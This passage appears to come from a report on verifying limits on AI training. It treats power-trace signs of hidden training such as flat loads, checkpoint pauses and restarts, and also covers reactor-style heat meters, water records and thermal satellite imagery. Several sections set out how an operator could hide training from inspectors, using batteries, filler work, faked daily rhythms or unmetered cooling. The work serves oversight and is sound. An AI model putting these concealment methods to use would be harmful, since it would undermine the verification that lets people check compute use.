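An eight-hour time difference halves the swing, and a twelve-hour difference eliminates it. Real demand isn't a perfect wave, so some variation would remain, but a site with users in Europe, Asia and America could have a weak daily rhythm even if it only answered their requests.

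A training site could also fake a daily rhythm. Slowing its chips at night to imitate Alibaba's 6% swing would idle only about 3% of its capacity, while adding a 30 MW swing with batteries would take about 115 MWh of storage.

### How much a flat load changes the odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to express how much a flat load should change an inspector's mind:

odds after = odds before × P(flat | hidden training) / P(flat | permitted work)

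The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the observation doesn't change the odds of hidden training, and a high ratio means it is strong evidence of hidden training.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured how common flat loads are at different kinds of site. Suppose that 1 in 20 inspected sites has a hidden large training run, and that 90% of those sites have a flat load, meaning a daily swing below 10%. The other 19 in 20 sites do three kinds of permitted work.

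| Permitted work | Share of permitted sites | Chance of a flat load | Flat sites, as a share of all permitted sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed fleet | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| Mainly offline inference | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Mainly online inference | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Total | 100% | | 56% |

The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.56, or about 1.6. If 50 of 1,000 sites hide training, 45 of them have flat loads, as do 532 of the 950 permitted sites. A flat load therefore raises the chance that a site hides training from 5% to 7.8%.

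Watching for longer would add little evidence. A site that is flat on Monday because of its offline work will probably be flat on Tuesday for the same reason, so the inspector can't multiply the odds by 1.6 for each new day.

A flat load is more informative when it conflicts with what the operator has declared. Suppose the operator says the site does only online inference for users in one country, and 10% of honest sites of that kind have flat loads. The likelihood ratio is 9, and the chance of hidden training rises from 5% to 32%. That justifies asking for request logs or visiting the site, but the operator is still probably honest. If overnight agents gave 30% of those honest sites flat loads, the chance would rise only to 14%.

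A daily rhythm shouldn't rule out hidden training either, because it is easy to fake. In the original example, finding a rhythm reduces the chance of hidden training from 5% to 1.2%. But if half of the operators who hide training add a fake rhythm, a site with a rhythm is more likely to be hiding training (6.2%) than one with a flat load (4.1%).

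## Llama 3's 54-day record: checkpoints, failures and restarts in the power trace

The lack of a daily rhythm in power use is weak evidence of training. Stoppages are a more specific sign, because a large training job tends to stop all at once. The best-documented case is in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes Meta's training of a language model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The run used up to 16,384 H100 chips and about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU's threshold.

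### 466 interruptions

Meta counted 466 interruptions over 54 days of the run. It had planned 47 of them, mostly to upgrade firmware or change the job's settings or data, and the other 419 were unexpected. The job stopped every 2.8 hours on average, or every 3.1 hours counting only unexpected interruptions. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on recovery software, gives Llama 3's mean time to failure as 2.7 hours, which probably includes the planned stops.

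| Cause of unexpected interruption | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs and their memory | 268 | 64% |
| Software bugs | 54 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Other | 30 | 7% |

Meta puts the GPU share at 58.7%, but this figure seems to come from a misprint. Meta lists 148 cases of faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, when 148 out of 419 is 35%.

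Meta reports that the job spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so it lost less than 130 of the 1,296 hours, or an average of under 17 minutes per interruption. The lost time includes pauses to save checkpoints and probably the work that the chips repeated after each failure. Chips draw full power while they repeat work, so the average dip in power was probably shorter than 17 minutes.

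No power trace of the run is public. Meta says only that the site's power can change by tens of megawatts when tens of thousands of chips all wait for a checkpoint, or when the job starts or stops. Latif and colleagues measured the training and idle power of an eight-chip H100 server, which allows a rough check. At those levels, Llama 3's 2,048 servers would draw 16 MW during training, and their power would drop by about 12 MW if they all went idle. Network equipment and cooling would add to both figures.

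The run's throughput also varied by 1–2% over the day because higher midday temperatures affected the chips' clock speed and voltage. An inspector could hardly use this as evidence of training, since the same chips would probably react to heat the same way during inference. The extra power used for cooling at midday could also hide the variation.

### What each event looks like

A synchronous job can't start until all its servers are available, so its power rises in one large step. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes 55 days on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips, 480 of which trained a 102-billion-parameter model. At the start of a session, the servers took a median of 31 minutes to load the saved state and the training data, and the chips were busy less than half the time. An outside meter would probably show a low, uneven load for half an hour and then a jump to full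 power.

A checkpoint pause is much shorter. The chips stop computing while they save the model's state, then resume. For Llama 3, each chip saved between 1 MB and 4 GB. If every chip had saved 4 GB, the total would have been about 66 TB, which Meta's storage system could write in 33 seconds at its sustained speed or nine seconds at its peak.

On Lablup's cluster, chip activity dipped about every 2 hours and 13 minutes for most of the run, exactly when writing to storage surged. Lablup estimates that each save took 18 to 32 seconds, based on the length of the surge in records taken every 30 seconds. The chips may have paused for less time, because the data passed through a buffer in ordinary memory on the way to storage. Lablup reports how busy the chips were but not how much power they drew.

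Larger jobs need more frequent checkpoints. If a save takes a time δ and failures come every M on average, a standard formula gives the interval that loses the least time:

T = √(2δM)

Lablup's cluster failed about every 56 hours and took 18 seconds to save a checkpoint, so the formula gives a best interval of 45 minutes between checkpoints. The operators waited three times as long. Llama 3's training run failed every 3.1 hours. If each save took 30 seconds, the best interval was 14 minutes, so a job of that size might pause to save about four times an hour.

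A failure causes a longer stop. The surviving chips wait for the failed one until a time limit expires. The software then ends the job, replaces the faulty server and restarts from the last checkpoint. Lablup's cluster took a median of 1.9 hours to resume in four automatic recoveries and 3.3 hours in 17 manual ones. Llama 3's average was much shorter, which suggests that Meta had automated more of the process. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days.

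When the run ends, power drops within seconds and stays low until the operator starts another job. A busy operator may start one immediately, which makes the final shutdown look like another restart.

In a fully synchronous job, each of these events affects every chip in the job, but the job may use only part of the site. Llama 3 used about two-thirds of a 24,000-chip cluster, and any work on the rest would have continued.

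The meter also has to record power often enough to show checkpoints and restarts. Many utilities record average power over 15 minutes. If Llama 3's servers were the only load, a 20-second checkpoint pause would lower that average by less than 2%, but a ten-minute restart within one interval would halve it.

### Why one fault can empty a whole site

A chip failure can cut a synchronous training job's power by three-quarters, but during inference it usually has little effect on a large site's power. Each inference server works on its own requests, so when one fails, the others continue and can take over its users. On a site the size of Llama 3's, losing one server would reduce power by about 0.05%. Some models are too large for one server and run on a group of them, but even a full group would usually be a small part of a large site.

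Inference workloads therefore don't easily explain frequent stops across a whole site. An outage can stop an entire service at once, but a company whose service failed eight times a day would soon lose users.

Scientific computing explains the stops more easily. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues write in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) that Google's methods for keeping training jobs running, including checkpoints, follow those of high-performance computing. A large weather or physics simulation also keeps thousands of processors in step, saves its state and restarts after a fault. The stops are therefore evidence of one large synchronous job, but the inspector needs other evidence that the job is training.

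Some training jobs don't stop when a chip fails. *FailBench* (2026) compared seven ways of distributing training by deliberately crashing workers, the processes that share the job. Six configurations halted after a single crash. Two designs lost only part of their capacity. In one, workers don't wait for each other, and in the other, they exchange results with a few neighbours at a time. An operator who used such a design for a large run would avoid most whole-site stops, though most large runs so far have been synchronous.

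### Recovery has become faster

Developers have worked to shorten these stops because idle chips are expensive. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on a family of models that preceded Llama 3, Google kept copies of the model's state in the chips' memory so that a job could recover from an intact one after a failure. The share of time spent on useful training rose from 85% to 97%.

Google then developed a system that drops the group of chips affected by a failure and keeps training at about 97% of normal throughput while that group recovers, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Each failure interrupts training for tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more when the whole job has to wait for healthy machines. Jouppi and colleagues explain that Google's newest training system, Ironwood, can also use optical switches to replace a faulty rack with a spare.

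But longer stops still happen. The Gemini 2.5 run had hardware failures several times an hour and spent 93.4% of its time computing. Dropping and restoring groups of chips took about half of the remaining time, and rare cases where this method failed took the other half, about 48 minutes a day each. If each of those rare cases lasted at least ten minutes, there were at most five a day on average, and possibly far fewer.

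Meta has reported similar progress. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later job on about 32,000 chips that spent 95–97% of its time on useful training. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with 3.8 unexpected ones for Llama 3. The job still stopped about every two and a half hours because it used twice as many chips as Llama 3's.

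One estimate for 100,000 chips is a failure every 18 minutes and a ten-minute restart, which would leave only 44% of the time for training. Restarting takes longer with more chips. Setting up the network connections alone takes 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

Their solution divides the job into replicas, groups of chips that each hold a full copy of the model. They tested it once at full scale, with 98,000 H100s in 12 replicas across four buildings. When they shut down one replica, all the chips stalled for about three minutes, and then the other 11 went on training. The lost replica's return delayed the job by another 100 seconds. Salpekar and colleagues expect to halve the first stall, and they calculate that useful training time would rise to 80%.

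With the same server figures as before, the stall could reduce a load of 97 MW by up to 74 MW, though chips waiting for others may draw more than idle ones. After the stall, the missing replica would lower the site's power by only about 6%. A meter on one building would show a much clearer change. If the replicas were spread evenly, each building held three, and losing one would cut that building's server power by about a quarter until the repair was finished.

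Checkpoint pauses are shrinking too. *FailBench* tested saving to disk, saving to memory, and saving only when a failure occurs. During normal running, these methods took between zero and 3.8% of training time. In Meta's new system, only one replica writes the model to permanent storage, about every 33 minutes. An inspector therefore shouldn't expect a visible pause at every checkpoint.

The time between stops is also a poor guide to the size of a job, because failure rates per chip vary so much. *TrainMover* cites a 1,024-chip job at Meta that failed every 7.9 hours, or once per 8,000 chip-hours. Llama 3 averaged about 51,000 chip-hours between failures, and the later Meta job about 83,000. At these rates, a site that stopped every three hours could be using anywhere from 2,700 to 28,000 chips.

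A long period without stops doesn't rule out training either. The longest session on Lablup's cluster ran for 223 hours, more than nine days. A much larger job would be unlikely to run that long without a fault, but an operator with good recovery software or smoothing could keep the power steady through most faults.

### What smoothing does to each event

Jensen and colleagues studied a power trace from a 40 MW cluster, in which a fault caused the steepest drop. Their filter limited the change to 2 MW per second, so the full drop would take at least 20 seconds to reach the grid.

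Short events lose some of their depth. Behind a filter like theirs, with a time constant of about ten seconds, a drop that lasts t seconds reaches this share of its full depth:

share = 1 − e^(−t/10)

A five-second pause would appear at 39% of its real depth, and a 30-second pause at 95%. The table applies this to a job like Llama 3, assuming a 12 MW drop. The last column gives the energy a battery would have to absorb, or filler work would have to use, to keep the load flat.

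| Event | Duration | Share of the drop that passes the filter | Energy needed to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint pause | 18–32 seconds | 83–96% | 60–107 kWh |
| Stall before continuing on fewer chips | 3 minutes | All | 0.6 MWh |
| Full restart | 10–17 minutes | All | 2–3.4 MWh |
| Restart as slow as Lablup's | 1.9–3.3 hours | All | 23–40 MWh |
| Final shutdown | Until the next job | All | 288 MWh per day |

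Batteries can cover the first three fairly cheaply. At the price of *EasyRider*'s prototype, 3.4 MWh of storage would cost about $1.6 million, and 40 MWh would cost $19 million. To hide every stop, an operator would have to size the battery for the longest one. No battery can hide the final shutdown for long, so the operator would need to start other work.

The backup batteries that many sites already have are less useful for smoothing the load. Lyu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing*, note that they typically last only minutes. Operators also keep them charged in case of a power cut, which leaves little room to absorb energy when the load drops. Even dedicated batteries may smooth only part of the variation. Lyu and colleagues cite an estimate of 40–60% for one common type, and a manufacturer's report of a 70% reduction.

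Filler work costs less. Running it through all of Llama 3's lost time would have taken at most about 1.6 GWh, or $160,000 at ten cents per kWh. That is less than 8% of the energy its servers used over the 54 days. The engineering is harder, because the filler has to keep running after the training job crashes and can't run on chips that are restarting.

Meta's smoothing responds to at least some failures. In the 98,000-chip test, the stall triggered a "power smoother", which delayed recovery by 45 seconds. The engineers later found a way to avoid the delay. Salpekar and colleagues don't report how much power the smoother added or for how long.

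Operators can also run other useful work while training pauses. *Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling* (2026) simulates a data centre that runs both training and inference. Its scheduler predicts each checkpoint, starts flexible inference tasks just before the pause, and winds them down as training resumes. This is meant to protect the grid, but it would also remove the dip in power from an inspector's record. The method depends on predicting the pause, so it suits checkpoints better than sudden failures.

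An operator can therefore probably hide even the long stops from an outside meter for a small fraction of the run's cost.

### Innocent stoppages

Power can dip without a job failing. Ardestani and colleagues describe software at Meta's 83,000-chip site that lowers the chips' power limits when a circuit approaches its maximum. In one test, they reduced a circuit's limit and ran a demanding job on some of its servers for one minute. Power on the lower-priority servers fell by about 7%, and their limits stayed low for another six minutes. On a site-wide meter, a similar dip could look like the loss of one replica out of 12.

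Limiting power on one circuit can also affect servers on other circuits. In a synchronous training job, slowing one server makes the others wait, so power drops across the whole job. In inference, only the limited servers would slow down. An inspector with meters on several circuits could look for this difference.

Problems on the grid can make a site drop its load suddenly. *EasyRider* cites a transmission fault in July 2024 after which 1.5 GW of data centres in Northern Virginia disconnected at the same time. A grid operator may also ask a site to reduce its load when supply is short. The inspector can check both explanations without relying on the site's operator, because the grid operator has its own records and other customers may have been affected.

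Maintenance and software updates are harder to check from outside. A company that serves users normally updates its servers in batches to keep the service available, which causes a series of small dips in power. Stopping everything at once suggests either a synchronous job or a service that can tolerate downtime, such as offline inference. A few such stops a month would be weak evidence, but several a day at irregular times would be a good reason to inspect the site.

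### Matching dips with records

An inspector with access to a site's records can test whether its power dips come from a synchronous job, most usefully by comparing power with hardware faults. Chips fail at a similar rate in training and heavy inference, but one server's fault stops thousands of others only in a synchronous job.

Suppose a site has 50 server faults in a week and eight large power dips a day. If the two were unrelated, each fault would have about a 1% chance of coming less than two minutes before a dip, so the inspector would expect at most one such match. If 25 of the 50 faults came just before a dip, chance could not explain it.

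Some dips will have no matching fault in the records. Lablup investigated 21 failures, and only ten left an error code that identified the server and the time. Others involved servers that slowed down without failing, or had no known cause. So a missing error code doesn't indicate that the operator deleted something.

Storage records can show what happened during the dip. Each checkpoint on Lablup's cluster wrote about 1.3 TB, usually from at least 50 of the 60 servers at once. After a restart, each server read about 200 GB before training resumed. Inference servers also read a model when they start, but inference doesn't require writing terabytes of model state every few hours. Simulations also write checkpoints, so the inspector would still need to examine the files or the program.

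The job scheduler's records should agree with both. If the operator declares thousands of independent inference jobs, one faulty chip shouldn't end them all in the same second. The operator controls most of these records and could falsify them, but the false versions would have to agree with each other and with a meter the operator can't alter.

The same comparison works between sites. Jouppi and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 trained on groups of 8,960 chips in multiple data centres. When a fault at one site pauses the whole job, power should dip at the others too. Repeated dips at distant sites within the same few seconds would be strong evidence that they share a job, especially if the sites are on separate grids. Because recovery now takes only tens of seconds, the inspector would need accurate clocks and power readings every few seconds, taken between the chips and any battery.

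## Reactor heat meters: measuring a site's power in its cooling water

An electricity meter misses any power that reaches the chips without passing through it. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, which an inspector can measure in the cooling system. Nuclear inspectors already measure heat this way at some research reactors.

### Checking a reactor's power by its heat

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't secretly making material for weapons. *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* describes the agency's advanced thermohydraulic power monitor, which measures the temperature and flow of water in a reactor's primary cooling loop to calculate the reactor's power and the total energy it has produced. Inspectors compare the results with the power the operator declared, and judge whether the reactor could have made a substantial amount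 of plutonium or other weapons material. The method still works if the operator rearranges the core, even though that would change the radiation around it.

The IAEA pays most attention to research reactors that produce more than 25 MW of heat. *Safeguards at research reactors* (Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm, 1996) explains that a reactor below about that level can't make 8 kg of plutonium in a year, the amount the IAEA assumes is enough for a bomb. At the time, about 10 of the roughly 180 research reactors and similar facilities under IAEA safeguards were above 25 MW.

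*Opportunities for Process Monitoring Techniques at Delayed Access Facilities* (Curtis, Gitau and colleagues, 2013) calls the monitor the most common of the extra measures at these larger reactors. Many smaller reactors have no pumped cooling loop to attach it to. Reid, Anzelon and Budlong-Sylvester write in *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards for Research Reactors* (2016) that the IAEA uses its own thermometers and acoustic flow meters at a "limited number" of high-power reactors. They report some success but think further investment could make the equipment more capable and practical.

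The IAEA's figures imply that a reactor makes at most about 0.9 g of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat. The IAEA Bulletin's *Verifying the Research* (2019) explains that inspectors can use the monitor to calculate how much plutonium a reactor has made and adjust how often they visit. Heat is a much less reliable measure of computation, because the energy used per operation varies widely.

The equipment around the sensors would suit a data centre well. The IAEA puts the monitor's computer in a cabinet that would show any tampering, gives it backup power, and encrypts any data the computer sends out. It also tests such systems for at least 90 days before installing them.

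Access to the pipes should be easier at a data centre than at a reactor. *Reactor monitoring and safeguards using antineutrino detectors* (2008), which argues for a rival method, calls the IAEA's need for access to the primary loop "quite invasive". A data centre's coolant isn't radioactive, and some ultrasonic meters measure flow from outside the pipe. Nuclear Engineering International reports that one such meter was about as accurate as older designs built into the pipe, and that the US nuclear regulator accepted it for measuring water flow at power reactors.

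### How wrong a heat meter can be

The IAEA's description of its monitor gives no accuracy figure, but measurements at other reactors give some idea of what to expect. *Managing Systematic Errors in the NBSR Thermal Power Calorimetric Measurements* (Şahin, MacDavid and Schwaderer, 2017) describes problems at a research reactor run by NIST, the US standards agency. The heat measurement on the reactor's secondary loop, which takes heat from the primary loop, showed about 29 MW with low-quality thermometers set at the wrong depth in the pipe. After engineers installed better fittings, it showed 20 MW, plus or minus 3 MW.

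The primary loop had errors too. Some of its thermometers had drifted. The staff had every reason to want accurate readings, but they largely failed to notice the drift because the calibration procedure didn't require a physical reference and the display didn't show each temperature separately. The engineers found the faulty sensors by putting them in a bath at a controlled temperature.

Power reactors do better. Nuclear Engineering International gives the standard allowance for error in US power measurements as 2%.

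### A 30 MW building

Each of the five buildings at Meta's 83,000-chip site draws around 30 MW. Argentina and Brazil each plan a research reactor with the same heat output, according to Mazzi (2025). The reactor method would therefore work at the right scale for a data centre building, if water carried the heat out of it. The heat that the water carries is

Q = ṁ c ΔT

Here ṁ is the mass of water flowing per second, c is the energy needed to warm a kilogram of water by 1 °C (4,186 joules), and ΔT is how much warmer the water is when it leaves the building than when it enters. If the water warms by 10 °C, removing 30 MW takes about 717 kg of water per second.

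Errors in flow and temperature combine as

δQ/Q = √[(δṁ/ṁ)² + (δΔT/ΔT)²]

Şahin and colleagues expect an error of about 0.2 °F, or 0.11 °C, from each of NIST's new temperature sensors. If two sensors' errors are independent, the difference between their readings is uncertain by about 0.16 °C, or 1.6% of a 10 °C rise. With a flow meter accurate to 1%, the total uncertainty is 1.9%, or 0.56 MW. Meta's site has one chip for every 1.8 kW of total power, so 0.56 MW corresponds to about 310 chips.

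| Measurement | Uncertainty or error | In a 30 MW building | In chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good sensors, 10 °C rise | 1.9% | 0.56 MW | 310 |
| Good sensors, 5 °C rise | 3.3% | 0.99 MW | 550 |
| US allowance for power reactors | 2% | 0.6 MW | 330 |
| NIST secondary loop, corrected | 15% | 4.5 MW | 2,500 |
| NIST secondary loop, before correction | 45% | 13.5 MW | 7,500 |

The second row shows that an ordinary operating choice, such as pumping more water, can make the measurement less accurate. Doubling the flow halves the temperature rise, so the same thermometer error causes twice the percentage error in the measured heat. At power reactors, by contrast, water flow is the largest source of uncertainty, according to Satou, Mizuki and colleagues (2004).

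Measuring for longer doesn't remove a constant error. An error of 0.56 MW adds up to 1.3 GWh over 100 days. That is enough energy to run 310 undeclared chips, which at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed could do about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold.

An inspector can reduce the error by calibrating the two thermometers together, since only the difference between their readings matters. In a data centre, unlike in a reactor, the heat comes from electricity, so the inspector can also put temporary electricity meters on the racks and compare their readings with the heat measurement under a known load.

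The inspector also needs to know which coolant the site uses. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, notes that many cooling loops use a mixture of water and glycol, which holds less heat than pure water. If the coolant holds 10% less heat per litre, an inspector who assumes pure water will overestimate the site's power by 11%. This error could lead to a false accusation, but it can't make a cheating site look compliant.

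### Finding power that the grid meter misses

Over a period long enough for temperatures to settle, energy in equals energy out:

heat = grid electricity + on-site generation + battery discharge − battery charging − losses outside the cooled area

The chips release their heat downstream of any battery, generator or cable that feeds them, so a heat meter measures all the power they use.

Suppose the grid meter at a site with five such buildings shows 150 MW, but the cooling water carries away 160 MW. Even if all five heat meters had the same 1.9% error, that would explain only 2.8 MW of the difference. The rest must come from a source that the grid meter doesn't record. How long the discrepancy lasts helps to identify that source. A 110 MWh battery could supply an extra 10 MW for 11 hours before it had to recharge. If the extra heat continues for days, the site probably has a generator or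 an unmetered cable.

An operator who wants to hide 10 MW from the heat meter has to remove that heat without passing it through the meter. If the cooling water warms by 10 °C, this would take 240 kg of water per second, which needs a pipe roughly 35 cm across at a typical flow speed. An inspector with access to the plant room and its drawings could look for such a pipe. The inspector could also check the plant's total cooling capacity. Reid and colleagues suggest the same check for reactors, since running one above its official rating needs more coolant flow and more capacity to reject heat. Data centres usually have spare cooling for breakdowns, so extra capacity alone is a reason to question the operator but doesn't show that heat is being hidden.

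Excess heat could help show that the site used undeclared power, which may itself break an agreement. A heat meter, like an electricity meter, measures only energy, so its readings couldn't help show that the site used the power for training.

### How pipes and tanks blur the record

Whether a heat meter can reveal a training stoppage that a battery hides from the grid meter depends on how much water lies between the chips and the thermometer. If the water mixes completely and flows at a steady rate, the measured temperature responds with a time constant of

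τ = M/ṁ

where M is the mass of water in the mixed part of the loop. At 717 kg per second, τ is about 140 seconds for 100 tonnes of water and 23 minutes for 1,000 tonnes. A drop in heat that lasts t seconds then reaches 1 − e^(−t/τ) of its full depth. For the repeating one-second cadence, the table uses the formula for a regular wave instead.

| Event | Visible with 100 tonnes | Visible with 1,000 tonnes |
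|---|---|---|
| One-second cadence | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 20-second checkpoint pause | 13% | 1.4% |
| 3-minute stall | 73% | 12% |
| 10-minute restart | 99% | 35% |
| 2-hour restart | 100% | 99% |

Both volumes are assumptions to show the range, not measurements from a large computing site. In a real cooling system, water also moves partly as a plug, without mixing, which delays a temperature change but doesn't flatten it. An inspector could measure the response directly by asking the operator to reduce the load by a known amount and timing the temperature change in the return pipe.

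The cadence is far too fast for this method to detect. In a 30 MW building, a 30% power swing every second would change the water temperature by about 0.003 °C, well below what NIST's sensors can resolve. A checkpoint pause might be visible in the smaller loop, where the water would cool by about 1 °C if power fell by three-quarters for 20 seconds.

A heat meter could therefore reveal a ten-minute restart if the operator smoothed the site's power with a battery, but not if the operator ran filler work on the idle chips. The filler would replace both the missing heat and the missing electrical load.

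The inspector also has to record flow continuously. Many cooling systems slow their pumps when the load drops, so the temperature difference may hardly change while the flow falls.

### Where to put the sensors

Masanet divides a typical large data centre's cooling into three loops. The first uses air or liquid to take heat out of the racks. The second carries it to a chiller, a machine that works like a refrigerator. The third carries the heat from the chiller outdoors, often through a cooling tower.

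A heat meter on the outdoor loop also counts the electricity that runs the chiller. If the chiller uses 1 MW for every 5 MW of heat it moves, a 30 MW computing load appears as 36 MW outdoors. The second loop is usually a better place to measure, because an inspector can measure a whole building's heat there by metering a few large pipes.

Some sites chill a tank of water at night, when electricity is cheap, and use it for cooling during the day. The tank can hide changes in heat much as a battery hides changes in power. Warming 1,000 tonnes of water by 10 °C absorbs 11.6 MWh, the heat a 30 MW building produces in 23 minutes. Hiding a 30 MW day–night swing would require absorbing 115 MWh, which would take about 9,900 tonnes of water, enough to fill four Olympic swimming pools. A heat meter between the racks and the tank avoids this problem.

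Heat reuse creates a similar gap, because a meter on the cooling towers wouldn't measure waste heat that a data centre sends to nearby buildings. The inspector can measure before the pipes divide or add a meter on the branch that leaves the site. A heating company that pays for the heat will probably have its own record, which the data centre's operator doesn't control.

Air-cooled buildings are harder to measure. Ardestani and colleagues report that Meta's site has no building-wide liquid cooling. Liquid cools the chips, but two cooling racks beside each rack of 36 chips transfer the heat from the liquid to the air in the hall. To remove 30 MW of heat with a 10 °C rise in air temperature, a building needs about 2,500 cubic metres of air per second. Air speed and temperature vary across large openings, so a 10% error would be unsurprising. That error would be 3 MW, or about 1,700 chips.

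An inspector could instead measure the heat carried by the liquid inside each rack, but Meta's site has about 2,300 of these racks, and the measurements would miss heat from any air-cooled parts. At such a site, extra electricity meters close to the racks would probably be cheaper and more accurate than heat meters, and they would also record power from hidden generators.

### Counting the water that evaporates

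A cooling tower removes heat mainly by evaporating water, so water use offers another estimate of a site's power. The mass that evaporates is

M = Q t/L

where t is the time and L is the energy needed to evaporate a kilogram of water, about 2.44 million joules at these temperatures. Rejecting 30 MW entirely by evaporation takes about 1,060 tonnes of water a day.

A site's water bill doesn't directly show how much water evaporates. Masanet distinguishes a site's water intake from its consumption, which is the intake minus any discharge. Cooling towers regularly discharge some water to stop minerals building up. If a tower discharges a quarter of its intake, a 30 MW building takes in about 1,410 tonnes a day. An inspector who assumed that all of it evaporated would estimate the building's power at 40 MW.

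Weather can make the power estimate too low or too high. On a cool day, some of the heat warms the air instead of evaporating water. If that share is 20%, the building evaporates only 850 tonnes and looks like a 24 MW site. In hot, dry weather, the incoming air can supply some of the heat that evaporates the water, so the estimate can be too high. If the tower serves a chiller, the chiller's own heat adds to the water use.

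Some sites evaporate hardly any water because they use dry coolers, which blow outside air over a closed coil of warm liquid. A low water bill therefore doesn't show that a site is idle or small. Estimates based on assumptions instead of meters are even less reliable. Masanet found that estimates of water use by US data centres could vary roughly 24-fold across the methods used in existing studies.

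Water records are still useful because a water utility may keep them independently of the data centre's operator. A warehouse that consumes 1,000 tonnes of water a day deserves a closer look, and so does a site whose water use doubles while its declared power stays the same. Water records alone can't establish a site's power precisely enough to support a finding.

### When the weather creates a daily rhythm

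Chillers and fans use more electricity in hot weather, so a site's total power can rise in the afternoon and in summer even if its chips' workload stays the same.

Ardestani and colleagues show this on one of Meta's main switchboards over the first ten months of 2025. Power for cooling and other mechanical equipment rose in summer and sometimes exceeded the 0.3 MW that planners had budgeted for it, alongside 2.7 MW for computing. The researchers recorded only the minute of highest power each day, so their data show the seasonal pattern but not how much the cooling power varied within a day.

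At the same ratio, a building with 30 MW of computing would have 3.3 MW for cooling. If cooling used half of that at night and all of it in the afternoon, the building's total power would vary by about 5% over the day. A training site with a constant workload could therefore have a daily power cycle nearly as strong as that of Alibaba's mixed fleet, peaking at a similar time of day.

Some newer designs may have little daily variation until the weather gets very hot. Masanet gives the example of chips that accept coolant at 45 °C, which a dry cooler can supply until the outside air reaches about 40 °C. Above that, a chiller has to provide some of the cooling. On such a site, power could jump on a hot afternoon and fall again in the evening without any change in the computing.

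An inspector can partly correct for this by comparing the site's power with local temperatures. Measuring heat between the racks and the chillers is more direct, because the reading leaves out the power the chillers use. If total power rises every afternoon but the heat from the racks stays level, the rise comes from the weather and is not evidence that the site serves users.

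## Rockdale and Eagle Mountain: heat and cooling equipment seen from above

Installing a heat meter requires access to a site's pipes, but an inspector can use satellites to observe the outdoor cooling equipment without the operator's permission. A large data centre usually releases its heat through long rows of fans on the roof or beside the building. A thermal satellite measures how warm this equipment is, and an ordinary satellite photograph shows how much of it there is. Electrical smoothing doesn't hide the equipment or its warmth, because the heat still has to leave the site.

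A thermal satellite photographed a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Epoch AI estimated the computing capacity of Meta's Eagle Mountain data centre in Utah partly from its cooling equipment.

### Why temperature isn't power

Every surface emits infrared radiation, and a hotter surface emits more. Each square metre emits

M = εσT⁴

T is the temperature in kelvin and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity, ε, is the ratio of the radiation the surface emits to what a perfect emitter would emit at the same temperature. It is close to 1 for most paint and roofing but much lower for bare metal. A thermal camera records part of this radiation, and software converts it into a temperature.

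Very little of a data centre's heat leaves as radiation. Warming a near-perfect emitter from 27 °C to 37 °C makes it emit an extra 64 watts per square metre. If a building releases 30 MW through coolers that cover 5,000 square metres, and running them warms their surfaces by 10 °C, the extra radiation is about 0.3 MW, or 1% of the heat. Nearly all the rest leaves in warm or moist air, which the camera can barely detect.

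The link between surface temperature and total heat also depends on the equipment. A dry cooler can release the same heat at a lower surface temperature if its fans run faster. A cooling tower evaporates water, so on a dry day its wet surfaces can be cooler than the surrounding air even at full load, and the tower might look colder than the roof of an idle building.

Weather also causes errors. If wind makes a warm surface lose heat to the air twice as easily, the temperature difference between them falls by about half. A dark roof in strong sunlight can be 30 °C warmer than the air even when no equipment is running beneath it. Clouds can block the view completely. To estimate megawatts from an image, an inspector would need to know the type of cooler, its fan speed and the local weather, and would ideally have metered readings from the same site for calibration.

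### The Rockdale image

In December 2025, SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal satellite images, released an image of what it said was a Bitcoin-mining company's main data centre in Rockdale, Texas. Each pixel covers 3.5 m by 3.5 m. SatVu reported distinct heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and said the pattern showed which parts of the site were active and which were dormant.

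*Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot Platforms owns a 700 MW mine in Rockdale, but SatVu did not name the operator of the site in the image or confirm that it was Riot's mine.

The image was also about two years old, although SatVu's release described it as showing "near-real-time activity". Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the company's first satellite, HotSat-1, took the image before its camera failed. According to ESA's *About HotSat-1*, the satellite worked only from June to December 2023.

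SatVu's release gave no temperatures, power figures or electricity records to compare with the image. The image is good evidence that parts of the site were running when the satellite passed overhead, but it doesn't show how much power they used.

The Rockdale site also shows that intense heat can come from work that isn't AI. Bitcoin miners run chips around the clock to search for a number that meets a set condition. A site can also change from one use to the other. Epoch AI's *Coreweave Helios* describes a 132 MW AI data centre in a converted cryptocurrency mine in Afton, Texas. An inspector relying on an old list of mines would misclassify it as a mine.

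### Free and commercial thermal images

The US government's Landsat satellites provide free thermal images, but with much less detail. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives Landsat 8's thermal resolution as 100 m and notes that clouds often leave gaps in the record. SatVu's current satellite, HotSat-2, has the same 3.5 m resolution as its predecessor.

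| | Landsat 8 | HotSat-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width of a thermal pixel | 100 m | 3.5 m |
| Pixels covering a 100 m × 300 m building | 3 | About 2,400 |
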